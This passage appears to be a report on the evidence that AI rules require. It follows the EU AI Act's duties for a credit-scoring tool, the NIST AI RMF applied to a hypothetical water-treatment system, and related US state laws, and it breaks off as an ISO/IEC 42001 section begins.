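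It is harder to say whether the bank becomes the provider when it buys a finished credit-scoring tool and retrains it on its own customers' data. Because the tool's purpose stays the same, the bank becomes the provider only if the retraining is a substantial modification. Article 3(23) of the Act defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in its initial conformity assessment and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose. If the vendor planned for buyers to retrain the tool and assessed the effects, the bank probably remains a deployer.

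If the vendor's conformity assessment did not cover the retraining, whether the bank becomes a provider largely depends on when a change "affects" compliance. On a strict reading, any retraining that shifts the error rates affects compliance, because the vendor's test results no longer describe the tool. On a lenient reading, retraining affects compliance only if the tool then falls short of a requirement, for instance by becoming less accurate than the vendor declared. The strict reading gives more weight to the test evidence, but it would make providers of many banks that retrain a bought tool. Under the lenient reading, a bank still has to repeat the tests to find out whether it has become a provider. The bank can reduce the uncertainty by having the vendor state in the contract which kinds of retraining the conformity assessment covers.

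## The evidence the EU AI Act requires for a high-risk system

Suppose a software vendor launches a new credit-scoring tool in January 2028, and an EU bank uses it on 2,000 loan applications a day. Credit scoring is on the Annex III list, so the high-risk requirements will apply to the tool from the start. Because the bank uses the tool unchanged, the vendor is the provider and the bank is a deployer. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the Act, shows what each will need.

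Articles 9 to 15 set requirements for the tool, and Article 17 sets requirements for its vendor. Few of these requirements include numerical thresholds. Harmonised standards may supply some, but the vendor mostly has to decide what is adequate and record its reasons.

### Risk management and testing

Article 9 comes first because the vendor must take the results of its risk management into account when meeting the other requirements. The vendor identifies the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, evaluates them for both normal use and foreseeable misuse, and adopts measures against them. The obvious risks of a credit-scoring tool are that it refuses credit to people who would have repaid and that it treats some groups worse than others. A foreseeable misuse is that clerks treat the score as the decision.

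The vendor must first remove or reduce a risk through design, as far as is technically feasible, rather than just warn about it in the manual. It must then add controls for the risk that remains. It must also give the bank information and, where appropriate, training.

One entry in the resulting risk file might concern applicants on parental leave, whom the tool could wrongly treat as unemployed. The vendor adds a field for leave and has the tool refer such cases to a clerk. Tests suggest that the error still affects 1 applicant in 2,000, which is one person a day at this bank. The vendor must then judge whether this residual risk is acceptable, and whether all the residual risks together are acceptable. The Act sets no numerical limit for acceptable risk, so an authority that disagrees will have to challenge the vendor's reasoning.

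The vendor must also test the tool before selling it, against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" set before the test. The Act does not define a probabilistic threshold, but a sensible reading is that the threshold should allow for chance. Suppose the vendor decides that the tool may wrongly refuse at most 8% of creditworthy applicants in any group, and that the test must show this with 95% confidence. It runs the tool on 1,000 self-employed borrowers who repaid their loans, and the tool refuses 60 of them. The measured rate is 6% and the true rate could be as high as about 7.4%, so the tool passes. If the tool had refused 6 of only 100 borrowers, the measured rate would still be 6%, but the true rate could exceed 11%, and the tool would fail.

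The vendor should keep a dated test plan as well as the test report. Without the plan, it can't prove that it chose the 8% before it saw the results.

### Data governance

Article 10 covers the data that the vendor uses to train, validate and test the tool. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors. They must also suit the place and setting where the bank will use the tool. For instance, a vendor that trained its tool on German loans and sells it to a Portuguese bank would have to consider whether employment contracts are similar in the two countries. If the vendor trains and tests the tool on data that reflect the Portuguese market, Article 42 presumes that it meets the requirement on place and setting.

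The vendor's record covers where the data came from, why any personal data were originally collected, how the data were labelled and cleaned, what assumptions were made and what gaps the data have. A well-known gap in loan data is that they show repayment only for applicants a bank accepted, so a tool trained on them has little information about the kinds of people banks used to refuse. If such a gap prevents compliance, the vendor has to work out how to address it. For example, a bank could accept a small random sample of applicants it would normally refuse, which costs money but produces the missing data.

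The vendor must also look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and take measures against them. This may require information such as applicants' ethnic origin, which is special category data. The Omnibus moved the permission to use such data for this purpose into a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers and to providers of other systems. The permission applies only where other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective, and the vendor must record why. Vendors can already rely on it while they prepare for the 2027 deadline.

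### The technical documentation

Under Article 11, the vendor must complete the technical documentation before the tool goes on sale and keep it up to date afterwards. The documentation has to demonstrate that the tool meets the requirements. Annex IV lists nine items, which for this tool might look as follows:

| Annex IV item | What the vendor's file contains |
|---|---|
| 1. General description | Intended purpose, version history, hardware and software needed, connections to the bank's systems, description of the user interface, instructions for use |
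| 2. Components and development | Design choices and the reasons for them, what the model optimises for, architecture, computing resources, data sources and preparation, assessment of human oversight, planned changes, test methods, signed and dated test reports, cybersecurity measures |
| 3. Monitoring, functioning and control | Expected accuracy overall and for groups such as the self-employed, foreseeable unintended outcomes, sources of discrimination, oversight measures, specifications for input data |
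| 4. Performance metrics | Why the rate of wrongful refusals is a suitable measure for this tool |
| 5. Risk management | Detailed description of the risk management system, with the risk file |
| 6. Changes | Each retrained or modified version and what changed |
| 7. Standards | Harmonised standards applied, or the vendor's other solutions |
| 8. Declaration | Copy of the EU declaration of conformity |
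| 9. Monitoring after sale | The monitoring plan and the method for evaluating the tool in use |

Item 2 is the longest and probably the most revealing. The vendor must describe the trade-offs it made to meet the requirements, such as choosing a model that predicts defaults slightly less well but is simple enough for clerks to understand. Item 4 takes up one line in the annex but is easy to get wrong. If 5% of borrowers default, a tool that approves everyone is right 95% of the time but useless to the bank. A vendor that reported only overall accuracy would have trouble defending that choice of metric.

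Small and medium-sized firms and small mid-caps may provide the same items in a simplified manner, on a form that the Commission must draw up. The form reduces the writing, but these firms must still meet the requirements.

### Logs, instructions and human oversight

Article 12 requires the tool to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help the vendor and the bank spot risks and substantial modifications and monitor the tool in use. The Act specifies the minimum contents of logs only for remote biometric identification, so the vendor has to decide what a credit-scoring tool should record. A useful entry would contain the time, the version of the tool, the input data, the score and the clerk's decision. The vendor and the bank must generally each keep the logs under their control for at least six months. At 2,000 applications a day, six months of logs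 would contain about 365,000 entries.

The instructions for use are the main evidence that the bank receives. Under Article 13 they must include:

- the tool's purpose, its tested accuracy and the circumstances that could reduce it;
- known or foreseeable circumstances of use that may create risks;
- the human oversight measures;
- changes that the vendor has already planned;
- the tool's expected lifetime and maintenance;
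- where relevant, how to collect, store and interpret the logs.

The instructions for use must also cover performance for particular groups "when appropriate", which should nearly always be the case for credit scoring. Article 13 does not entitle the bank to the technical documentation, which the vendor keeps for the authorities. A bank that wants to read the test report on self-employed borrowers has to secure that right in the contract.

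Article 14 requires the vendor to design the tool so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its scores, and stop it. The vendor must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. The vendor records its assessment of the oversight measures in the technical documentation, but whether the oversight works depends largely on the bank.

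If the tool recommends refusing 30% of applications and the bank reviews every refusal, its clerks have 600 cases a day. At five minutes a case this takes 50 hours, or about seven full-time employees. If the bank assigns only two people, they have less than a minute and a half for each case. The Act doesn't prescribe a minimum time, but the bank could use the logs to measure how often clerks disagree with the tool. A rate close to zero could mean that the tool is very good or that nobody is really checking. The bank can find out which by inserting a few scores it knows to be wrong.

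### Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity

Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the tool's life. It sets no minimum, although it requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. The vendor must declare the tool's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use. The bank can then compare the declared accuracy with its own results, and the vendor has a reason not to exaggerate.

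Robustness means the tool copes with errors and inconsistencies. The vendor might test what happens when an applicant leaves a field blank or when the bank's system sends monthly income instead of annual income. A tool that keeps learning after its sale needs additional safeguards against feedback loops. If it learns only from loans the bank granted on its advice, an early mistake about self-employed people could persist, because the bank would rarely lend to them and so the tool would get little evidence that they repay.

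For cybersecurity, the vendor must address attacks specific to AI where appropriate. Someone might tamper with the training data, extract confidential information from the model or write an application that tricks the model into giving it a good score. As evidence, the vendor provides the results of its robustness and security tests, a description of the protective measures and, where needed, a fallback plan. The EU also clarified in the Omnibus that a system meets the cybersecurity part of Article 15 if it meets the relevant conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products.

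### The quality management system

Article 17 requires the vendor to have written policies, procedures and instructions on thirteen subjects, including design control, testing, data management, record-keeping, incident reporting and the handling of modifications. An accountability framework must also set out the responsibilities of management and staff. If the vendor retrains the tool, for example, the procedure should identify who approves the new version and which tests come first.

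The quality management system should be proportionate to the vendor's size, and many smaller firms may meet parts of the requirement in a simplified way. A bank that builds its own tool can largely rely on the internal governance rules it already follows under EU financial law, but it still needs the Act's risk management, post-market monitoring and incident reporting.

### Conformity assessment, declaration and registration

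Article 43 determines who checks the result before the tool goes on sale:

| Type of system | Procedure |
|---|---|
| Biometric systems whose provider has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications | The provider chooses between internal control and a notified body |
| Other biometric systems | A notified body assesses the system |
| All other Annex III systems, including credit scoring | The provider assesses the system itself |
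| AI in products under Section A of Annex I | The provider follows the product law's procedure, which must also cover the AI Act's requirements |

Common specifications are technical rules that the Commission may adopt if suitable harmonised standards are missing. The market surveillance authority acts as the notified body for biometric systems that police, immigration or asylum authorities will use. If a system falls under both Section A of Annex I and Annex III, the product law's procedure applies.

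For the credit-scoring tool, the vendor carries out three checks under Annex VI. It verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17. It examines the technical documentation to assess whether the tool meets the requirements. It also verifies that the design process and the monitoring after sale match the documentation. Annex VI does not require new tests. The vendor can hire an outside auditor for its own reassurance, but the auditor has no formal role in the procedure.

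A notified body has much stronger powers to check. It can demand further evidence, access the data sets, and run its own tests if it is not satisfied with the provider's. As a last resort, it can examine the trained model. After approval, it audits the provider periodically. Its certificates are valid for at most four years for Annex III systems and five for products.

When the vendor has finished its assessment, it signs an EU declaration of conformity under its "sole responsibility". The declaration identifies the tool, the signatory and any harmonised standards applied. Because a credit-scoring tool processes personal data, the declaration must also state that the tool complies with EU data protection law. A bank that later discovers a privacy problem can therefore point to the vendor's signed statement that the tool complied. The vendor then adds the CE marking, which indicates conformity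 on European products. For purely digital systems, the marking appears in the interface or behind a machine-readable code.

Finally, the vendor registers itself and the tool in an EU database that is mostly open to the public. The entry describes the tool's purpose, data and operating logic, and includes a copy of the declaration and the instructions for use. Since the instructions contain the declared accuracy, a refused applicant or a competing vendor will be able to look it up. The test reports behind the figure stay in the vendor's file. A private bank doesn't have to register its use of the tool, but public authorities must register theirs.

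If the vendor later makes a substantial modification, it must repeat the conformity assessment. Retraining does not count as a substantial modification if the vendor planned and documented it in the first assessment. A vendor that expects to retrain every quarter therefore has good reason to describe in advance how it will retrain and how far performance may shift.

### Monitoring after the sale

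Article 72 requires the vendor to collect and analyse data on the tool's performance for as long as the tool is in use. The monitoring plan is part of the technical documentation, so the vendor has to write it before the first sale. Much of the data will have to come from the bank, which knows who applied, who received a loan and who repaid. The bank must inform the vendor "where relevant", which the two could interpret differently, so the contract should specify which figures the bank sends and how often.

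With 2,000 applications a day, the vendor can detect some problems quickly. If a tenth of applicants are self-employed, about 6,000 of them apply in a month, and a rise in their refusal rate from 30% to 33% would clearly exceed chance variation. For a group that makes up 1 in 200 applicants, the vendor gets only 300 applications a month and would need at least three months to detect the same rise. Either rise could have another cause, such as a recession, so the vendor would have to investigate before blaming the tool.

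A vendor that has reason to think the tool no longer meets the requirements must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, depending on the problem, and must tell the banks that use it.

### Serious incidents

Some failures also require a report to the authorities. A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. For credit scoring, the most likely case is a breach of the rules against discrimination. Article 73 sets these deadlines:

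| Incident | Latest date for the report |
|---|---|
| Widespread infringement, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days after the provider or deployer becomes aware |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Other serious incidents | 15 days |

These deadlines are the latest the vendor may report. It must report as soon as it has established a causal link between the tool and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. If a person has died, it must report as soon as it suspects a link. It may send an incomplete report first and the rest later.

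Suppose that on 3 March 2028 the bank discovers that an update has made the tool treat parental leave as unemployment and wrongly refuse several hundred applicants, most of them women. The bank must immediately inform the vendor and then the authority. The vendor has until 18 March to report. Under Article 73 the period can begin when the deployer becomes aware, so a bank that waits ten days may leave the vendor only five days to report. If banks in several countries use the same version, the error may count as a widespread infringement, and the deadline could be 5 March.

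The vendor then has to investigate and correct the error, but it must inform the authorities before altering the tool in a way that could obscure the causes. A developer who installs a fix on the first evening without informing them could breach this rule, even in good faith. Keeping an exact copy of the faulty version makes it easier to repair the tool quickly without destroying evidence.

### What the bank holds

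The bank's file is much shorter. Article 26 does not require it to test the tool or to write technical documentation. It does not always demand a written record either, but a bank without one would struggle to prove that it had met its duties. Its file would contain:

- the vendor's instructions for use and the bank's own procedures for following them;
- the names, training and authority of the clerks who oversee the tool;
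- checks that the input data under the bank's control are relevant and sufficiently representative;
- monitoring results and any warnings sent to the vendor or the authorities;
- the logs under the bank's control;
- the notice telling applicants that the bank uses a high-risk AI system in deciding on their loans;
- the data protection impact assessment, where data protection law requires one, and the fundamental rights impact assessment under Article 27.

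If the bank has reason to think the tool presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use of the tool and inform both the authority and the vendor or distributor. As a regulated financial institution, the bank meets the general duty to monitor the tool by complying with the governance rules in EU financial law.

Refused applicants can complain to a market surveillance authority and obtain an explanation of an individual decision, according to the summary of Articles 85 and 86 in Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*. To explain a refusal from four months ago, the bank would probably need the log entry, the version of the tool in use at the time and the clerk's reasons. The vendor's average accuracy figures would not help that applicant much.

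### Supervision and fines

The national financial supervisor is normally the market surveillance authority for the bank's use of the tool. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has had exclusive competence over AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or group. The exceptions are AI used in Annex I products, critical infrastructure or the administration of justice, and systems provided by law enforcement, border authorities, or financial institutions in connection with their financial services.

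The vendor's tool is a conventional scoring model, so the AI Office has no role. If a chatbot company built a scoring tool on its own language model, the AI Office would supervise the company and the financial supervisor would still supervise the bank. A bank that developed both the language model and the scoring tool would stay under its financial supervisor.

Companies supervised by the AI Office report serious incidents to it. The Office can inspect premises and order a company to explain its system and preserve data that may serve as evidence. It can accept binding commitments from a company instead of finding it non-compliant. If a company refuses to cooperate, the Office can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of the company's average daily income or turnover. A national authority that suspects a breach can ask the Office to act, and the Office must answer within four months.

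For a large vendor with a turnover of €2 billion, the usual maximum fine of 3% is €60 million. A small vendor with a turnover of €20 million is subject to the lower ceiling, so its maximum fine is €600,000. Authorities must consider factors such as how serious the breach was, how many people it affected, whether it was intentional and whether the company reported it.

Article 99(4) lists the duties that carry these fines. It includes providers' duties under Article 16 and deployers' duties under Article 26, but not Articles 72 and 73 themselves. If the vendor conceals a serious incident, a national authority may have to rely on penalties in national law, or argue that the vendor's quality management system lacked a proper reporting procedure. The AI Office has a clearer power, because it can fine the companies it supervises for breaching any applicable provision of the Act.

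### The objection to self-assessment

Critics can fairly say that the vendor assesses its own tool. It chooses the 8% threshold, selects the test data, runs the tests and reviews its own file to decide whether it has passed. No outsider has to see the test reports before the bank starts using the tool on 2,000 people a day. Even an honest vendor may miss a risk, since the people who overlooked it in design are likely to overlook it again in the assessment.

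Defenders answer that the checks come later and have consequences. The vendor has accepted legal responsibility in a signed declaration. An authority can demand full access to its documentation and data sets, and to its source code if other checks prove insufficient. In a recital of the original Act, the legislators also gave a practical reason for the choice: professional certifiers had limited experience and mostly knew product safety. Requiring a notified body for every scoring tool could have created long queues for assessments of doubtful quality.

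Article 43(6) also allows the Commission to extend assessment by notified bodies to the other Annex III systems without a new law. The Commission has to consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. But evidence that internal control fails will come mostly from tools already in use, so any change would come too late for the people those tools had already wrongly refused.

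The defenders' argument is sound only if authorities inspect. In the explanatory memorandum to its 2021 proposal for the Act, the Commission estimated that compliance would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth some €170,000. Verification could add €3,000 to €7,500, for a total of €9,000 to €14,500. If authorities caught one offender in fifty and always imposed the maximum fine, the small vendor's expected fine would be €12,000, roughly what it would save by not complying. Losing the right to sell the tool would cost it more, but authorities will often impose less than the maximum fine. Several national authorities were slow to start, which was one of the reasons for the Omnibus, and this suggests that inspections may be rare at first.

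The Commission's estimate that human oversight would cost the user of a system €5,000 to €8,000 a year is old and looks low for this case. That amount would not pay for even one of the seven clerks who review the bank's refusals. Some of them would probably have reviewed loans anyway, so the Act is not responsible for the whole expense. Still, a bank that budgets by the Commission's figure will have too few people to check 600 refusals a day.

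## What the NIST framework asks for and when it becomes binding

In the United States, no general federal law makes the vendor of a credit-scoring tool keep a file like the one the AI Act requires. The NIST framework describes much of the same work, including risk assessment, testing, human oversight and monitoring, but as outcomes that an organisation may choose to pursue. NIST divides its four functions into 19 categories and 72 subcategories:

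| Function | Categories | Subcategories | Subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | 6 | 19 | Policies, responsibilities, training, culture, outside feedback, suppliers |
| Map | 5 | 18 | Context, type of system, benefits and costs, components, effects on people |
| Measure | 4 | 22 | Choice of metrics, tests, tracking of risks, feedback on the measurements |
| Manage | 4 | 13 | Priorities and responses, resources, third-party systems, incidents and monitoring |

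Most organisations would start with Govern and then Map, but NIST lets them take the functions in any order and select only some subcategories. A firm that has adopted ten of the 72 subcategories can therefore truthfully say it uses the framework. NIST's online companion, the Playbook, lists suggested actions for each subcategory, and NIST says users can borrow "as many – or as few" of these as they like.

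Many of the tests under Measure concern seven characteristics of a trustworthy system, which NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) lists as follows:

- valid and reliable: it does its intended job correctly and consistently;
- safe: under defined conditions it does not endanger life, health, property or the environment;
- secure and resilient: it withstands attacks and unexpected events, or recovers from them;
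- accountable and transparent: people can find out what it did and who is responsible;
- explainable and interpretable: people can understand how it reached an output and what the output means;
- privacy-enhanced: it protects personal information;
- fair, with harmful bias managed.

These characteristics can conflict. For instance, techniques that protect privacy can make a system less accurate when data are sparse. NIST notes that analysis can show that such a trade-off exists, but not how to resolve it.

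NIST's definition of "safe" is also narrower than the AI Act's concept of risk, which includes risks to fundamental rights. Under the NIST framework, a wrongly refused loan is mainly a failure of validity or fairness, so a system that can cause physical harm is a better example of how NIST treats safety.

### One risk through the four functions

Suppose an American water utility buys an AI system that sets the chlorine dose for river water. The vendor trained it mostly on data from ordinary weather. After a violent storm, the river could be muddier than it ever was in the training data, and the system might add too little chlorine to kill the germs.

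| Function | What the utility does | Records |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Lists the system in its inventory, names the people responsible and adopts a method for judging risk | Inventory entry, list of responsibilities, risk policy |
| Map | Describes the river, the plant and the system's limits, estimates how likely and how serious a storm failure would be, and sets its risk tolerance | Description of context, risk entry, statement of tolerance |
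| Measure | Replays past storms in a simulation and counts the failures | Test plan, test report |
| Manage | Adds an automatic switch to a high fixed dose, plans what operators do in a storm, and decides whether to use the system | Response plan, signed decision, statement of residual risk |

Once the system is running, the utility monitors it and records incidents. A reviewer could then trace the storm risk from its first entry, through the tests, to the person who accepted it. Five subcategories matter most for judging whether these records prove anything.

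### The subcategories that bear on proof

**MAP 1.5** calls for a documented risk tolerance. The utility might, for example, tolerate at most one case of underdosing every ten years. Many organisations are less precise. A typical method, described in the Playbook text reproduced by the compliance site myctrl.tools, multiplies impact by likelihood and places the score on a scale such as red, amber and green. A colour is hard to compare with test results unless the organisation also records the failure rate it represents.

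Unlike the AI Act, the NIST framework does not require an organisation to fix its threshold before testing, and NIST expects tolerances to change over time. A utility could raise its tolerance after a disappointing test result and still follow the framework, so a reviewer should check the date on the tolerance statement.

**MEASURE 2.1** calls for documenting the test sets, metrics and tools so that someone else could repeat the test. NIST's *Measure*, part of the Playbook, also recommends recording metrics the organisation considered but did not use, which makes selective reporting easier to spot. If the utility considered counting the minutes of underdosing but reported only the average dose, a reviewer would want to know why.

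Under **MEASURE 2.6**, the organisation demonstrates that the system is safe. It evaluates the system regularly and shows that the residual risk is within the organisation's tolerance and that the system can fail safely, particularly beyond the limits of its knowledge. In the Playbook, NIST suggests stress tests, tests that recreate past incidents and near misses, and deliberate disruption to see how the system responds. The organisation should also document the conditions in which the system has failed safely.

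Suppose the utility replays 200 storms, and in all but one either the system sets the right dose or the fallback takes over. With five such storms a year, a failure rate of 1 in 200 means one case of underdosing every 40 years, well within the tolerance. But with only 200 tests, the true rate could be as high as about 2.35%, at 95% confidence. That would mean a case every eight and a half years, which exceeds the tolerance.

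NIST recommends reporting measures of uncertainty but does not specify whether the best estimate or the upper bound has to be within the tolerance, so the utility could choose the best estimate and declare the system safe. The utility also does not need an outsider to agree, because MEASURE 1.3 allows the assessors to be its own experts, as long as they were not front-line developers of the system.

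**MANAGE 1.1** calls for a decision on whether the system achieves its purpose and whether to proceed. NIST's *Manage*, the Playbook page for this function, recommends weighing the risks against the benefits and considering alternatives without AI, which for the utility might be a controller that follows a fixed formula. The framework also contains something close to a stopping rule. If, for example, severe harm is occurring or catastrophic risks are present, development and deployment should stop until the organisation can manage the risk sufficiently. The organisation itself judges whether it can do so.

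**MANAGE 1.4** calls for organisations to document the residual risks to buyers and end users. It defines residual risk as "the sum of all unmitigated risks", although NIST uses the ordinary definition elsewhere in the framework. Read literally, the MANAGE 1.4 definition could leave out the storm risk, because the fallback mitigates it, even though one storm in 200 still got through. The record is more useful if it includes what remains of the risks the organisation has reduced.

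Telling customers about residual risks is only a suggestion in the Playbook. The utility's vendor could document that its system is unreliable in muddy water, keep the document to itself and still have done what MANAGE 1.4 describes. To be sure of seeing the document, the utility would need a contract requiring the vendor to share it.

### Profiles and the unfinished revision

NIST adapts the framework to particular technologies and sectors through documents called profiles. On 26 July 2024 it published the Generative AI Profile, which applies to systems that produce text, images or other content. The profile covers twelve risks, including confidently stated falsehoods, leaks of personal data and easier access to information about weapons of mass destruction. It suggests actions for each risk and links them to the framework's subcategories.

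A profile for critical infrastructure would be more relevant to the water utility, but so far only a concept note from April 2026 exists. *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) describes plans to guide operators on risk management and help them communicate their requirements to developers and suppliers. Its examples include monitoring systems that detect when conditions leave the "verified regions of validity". The storm would test this kind of detection. The note contains no test methods or thresholds.

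NIST has also been working on more specific guidance about evidence:

- It consulted until 31 March 2026 on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which covers standardised automatic tests of language models.
- In July it released templates for public documentation of AI systems. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026), NIST intends to submit the final draft to a standards organisation.
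- In August it published a draft of NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a four-stage method for designing an evaluation around an organisation's own goals. Comments closed on 6 October.

The benchmark and evaluation drafts could eventually make MEASURE 2.1 and 2.6 harder to satisfy, because a reviewer could ask why an organisation departed from a published method. The drafts will not specify a risk tolerance. The US Treasury has a version of the framework for financial firms.

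NIST lists only version 1.0 of the framework on its website, although several other websites report a "version 2.0". A contract that requires compliance with "AI RMF 2.0" today therefore refers to a document that does not exist. NIST states that it is revising version 1.0 and will update the Playbook afterwards. In 2023 it planned a formal review by 2028 and said that major revisions would change the first digit of the version number, so the revised framework could be either 1.1 or 2.0.

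### The defence in Texas law

Texas has given NIST's guidance some legal force through an AI law that took effect on 1 January 2026. The Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025) prohibits, among other things, developing or deploying an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, or in a way that intentionally aims to encourage suicide, violence or crime.

Only the attorney general can sue under the law, and only after giving the company 60 days to correct the violation. If the company does not correct it, the penalty is $10,000 to $12,000 for each violation that a court considers curable and $80,000 to $200,000 for each one it does not. A continuing violation can cost up to $40,000 a day.

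A company has a defence if it both discovered the violation through an internal review and substantially complies with the most recent version of NIST's Generative AI Profile. It can instead comply with another nationally or internationally recognised AI risk management framework, which presumably includes the main NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001. A company that discovers a violation through testing or a user complaint has a defence without following any framework.

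The law does not define the "substantial compliance" that the defence requires, and the term is hard to apply to a profile whose suggestions are all optional. Read literally, the defence also protects a company that discovers a violation and does nothing about it, though a court might well resist that reading. Because the law refers to the most recent version of the profile, NIST can change what the defence requires without any vote in Texas.

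The defence probably matters less than its prominence suggests. Several of the main prohibitions require intent, and under the law, worse results for one group do not by themselves prove intent to discriminate. A lender whose scoring tool is biased by accident would therefore not violate the ban on discrimination, and would not need the defence. If a lender discriminates on purpose, it already knows about the violation and cannot later discover it, unless one department discriminated and another found out.

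The records may be more useful in an investigation. After a consumer complaint, the attorney general can demand a description of the system's purpose and data, the metrics used to evaluate it, its known limitations and the monitoring after deployment. An organisation that has worked through Map and Measure will have most of this ready.

### Colorado's replaced law

Colorado planned a stronger incentive and then dropped it. Its 2024 AI Act would have required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care, and deployers to carry out annual impact assessments. It also offered a defence to companies that followed the NIST framework or ISO/IEC 42001. The state postponed the act from February to 30 June 2026 (Lowenstein Sandler, *Colorado's AI Landscape*). A federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement on 27 April (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*).

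On 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, so the 2024 act never took effect. The new law, SB 26-189, passed the Senate by 34 votes to 1 and the House by 57 to 6 (Nixon Peabody, *Colorado legislature passes bill to repeal and replace the Colorado AI Act*, 2026). It covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about people, such as whether they get access to education. The law applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency*, 2026).

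The replacement drops the duty of care and the annual assessments but keeps transparency, disclosure and record-keeping duties. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* reports that violations carry a penalty of up to $20,000 each and that only the attorney general can enforce the law. According to the compliance vendor GLACIS (2026), following NIST or ISO/IEC 42001 is still sound practice but is no longer a statutory defence in Colorado. Companies that adopted the NIST framework mainly for that defence now have less reason to maintain it, although their records should still help with the new documentation duties.

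### Contracts and reasonable care

A contract can bind a vendor to the framework regardless of what state legislatures do. But a clause requiring the vendor to "follow the NIST AI RMF" achieves little, because the vendor can choose which subcategories to adopt and set its own risk tolerance. The water utility would do better to name the records it wants, such as the test documentation under MEASURE 2.1 and the residual risks under MANAGE 1.4, and to write its tolerance of one case in ten years into the contract. If the vendor fails to deliver, the utility can claim a breach. Public buyers can put the same terms into their tenders, and US federal agencies have additional duties.

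The framework may also matter in court when no statute or contract mentions it. Someone made ill by the water could sue the utility for negligence, and the court would ask whether the utility had taken reasonable care. Widely used guidance can serve as evidence of what a careful organisation does, although a court need not treat it as decisive. Crowell & Moring's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* says that NIST's draft profile on AI and cybersecurity could become a "de facto benchmark" for regulators, agencies and plaintiffs. That profile supplements NIST's Cybersecurity Framework rather than the AI framework, but the same reasoning applies.

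Records can help either side in such a case. The storm tests show that the utility took the danger seriously, but its statement of residual risk shows that it knew the fallback could fail. If it used the system anyway, the case would depend heavily on how well it had explained that decision under MANAGE 1.1.

### Federal pre-emption

Federal law could override, or pre-empt, state laws that refer to the framework. The Trump administration has pressed for this through an executive order of 11 December 2025, an AI Litigation Task Force at the Department of Justice and a White House proposal of March 2026. GLACIS points out that only Congress or a court can pre-empt a state law, and neither had done so by June 2026. The order blocking Colorado's 2024 act was temporary, and the state legislature itself replaced the act.

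Governor Greg Abbott anticipated this conflict when he signed the Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (2025). He said it was unclear what federal law might ultimately say, and that if it prohibited states from enforcing AI rules, he would instruct state agencies to protect Texas's federal funding. If Congress pre-empted the Texas law, the defence it provides would be irrelevant because there would be no state penalty to defend against. Contracts that refer to the framework would probably survive, and negligence claims might too, depending on how broadly Congress wrote the federal law.

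### Does the framework reduce harm?

Critics can object that an organisation sets its own tolerance, chooses its subcategories and judges its own results. In comments on the second draft of the framework, UC Berkeley recommended that organisations measure and respond to all "identified risks" rather than only the "most significant" ones. In the final text, organisations start with the most significant risks when measuring and document any they leave unmeasured, but MANAGE 1.3 still calls for responses only to risks they consider a high priority. A rare but catastrophic risk could fall outside that group if the organisation underestimates it.

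NIST gave little evidence in 2023 that the framework makes systems safer. It left evaluations of the framework's effectiveness, including ways to measure improvements in trustworthiness, to future work. It listed nine benefits that users can expect, such as better processes, clearer decisions, a stronger safety culture and more capacity for testing. All nine concern how the organisation works or what it knows, not whether accidents or wrongful decisions become less common. NIST acknowledged that the framework alone will not create the incentives needed for effective risk management.

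Such evidence would be hard to collect, so its absence does not show that the framework fails. A researcher could compare incidents at organisations that use the framework with incidents at those that do not, but the organisations that use it may have been more careful to begin with. They may also record more incidents because they look for them.

The usual reply is that a framework for every sector cannot prescribe a single failure tolerance or test. A failure rate acceptable for film recommendations would be far too high for drinking water. TechNet (2025), a network of technology executives whose members include leading AI developers, praised NIST for planning a flexible standard on testing "rather than mandating prescriptive TEVV methods" (TEVV is NIST's abbreviation for testing, evaluation, verification and validation). TechNet's members have an obvious interest in avoiding mandatory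 tests, but that does not make the argument wrong.

Flexibility is easier to defend where other rules set the limits. NIST tells organisations to follow existing legal and professional criteria for risk, so the water utility cannot choose a tolerance that violates drinking water standards. Where no such criteria exist, NIST asks organisations to define a "reasonable" tolerance and leaves them to decide what that means. Many new uses of language models, such as companion chatbots, lack such criteria, and the critics' objection is hardest to answer in these cases.

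## What an ISO 42001 certificate proves, and how the EU's own standard differs

A company can get outside confirmation of how it manages AI, which the NIST framework does not offer, by hiring a certification body to audit it against ISO/IEC 42001. The certificate means that auditors read a sample of records, interviewed staff and concluded that the company's AI management system met the standard, but they may not have tested any of its AI systems.

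The vendor of the credit-scoring tool might seek a certificate before the tool launches in January 2028. Suppose the vendor has 40 AI systems, including those it uses internally.

### The clauses that produce evidence

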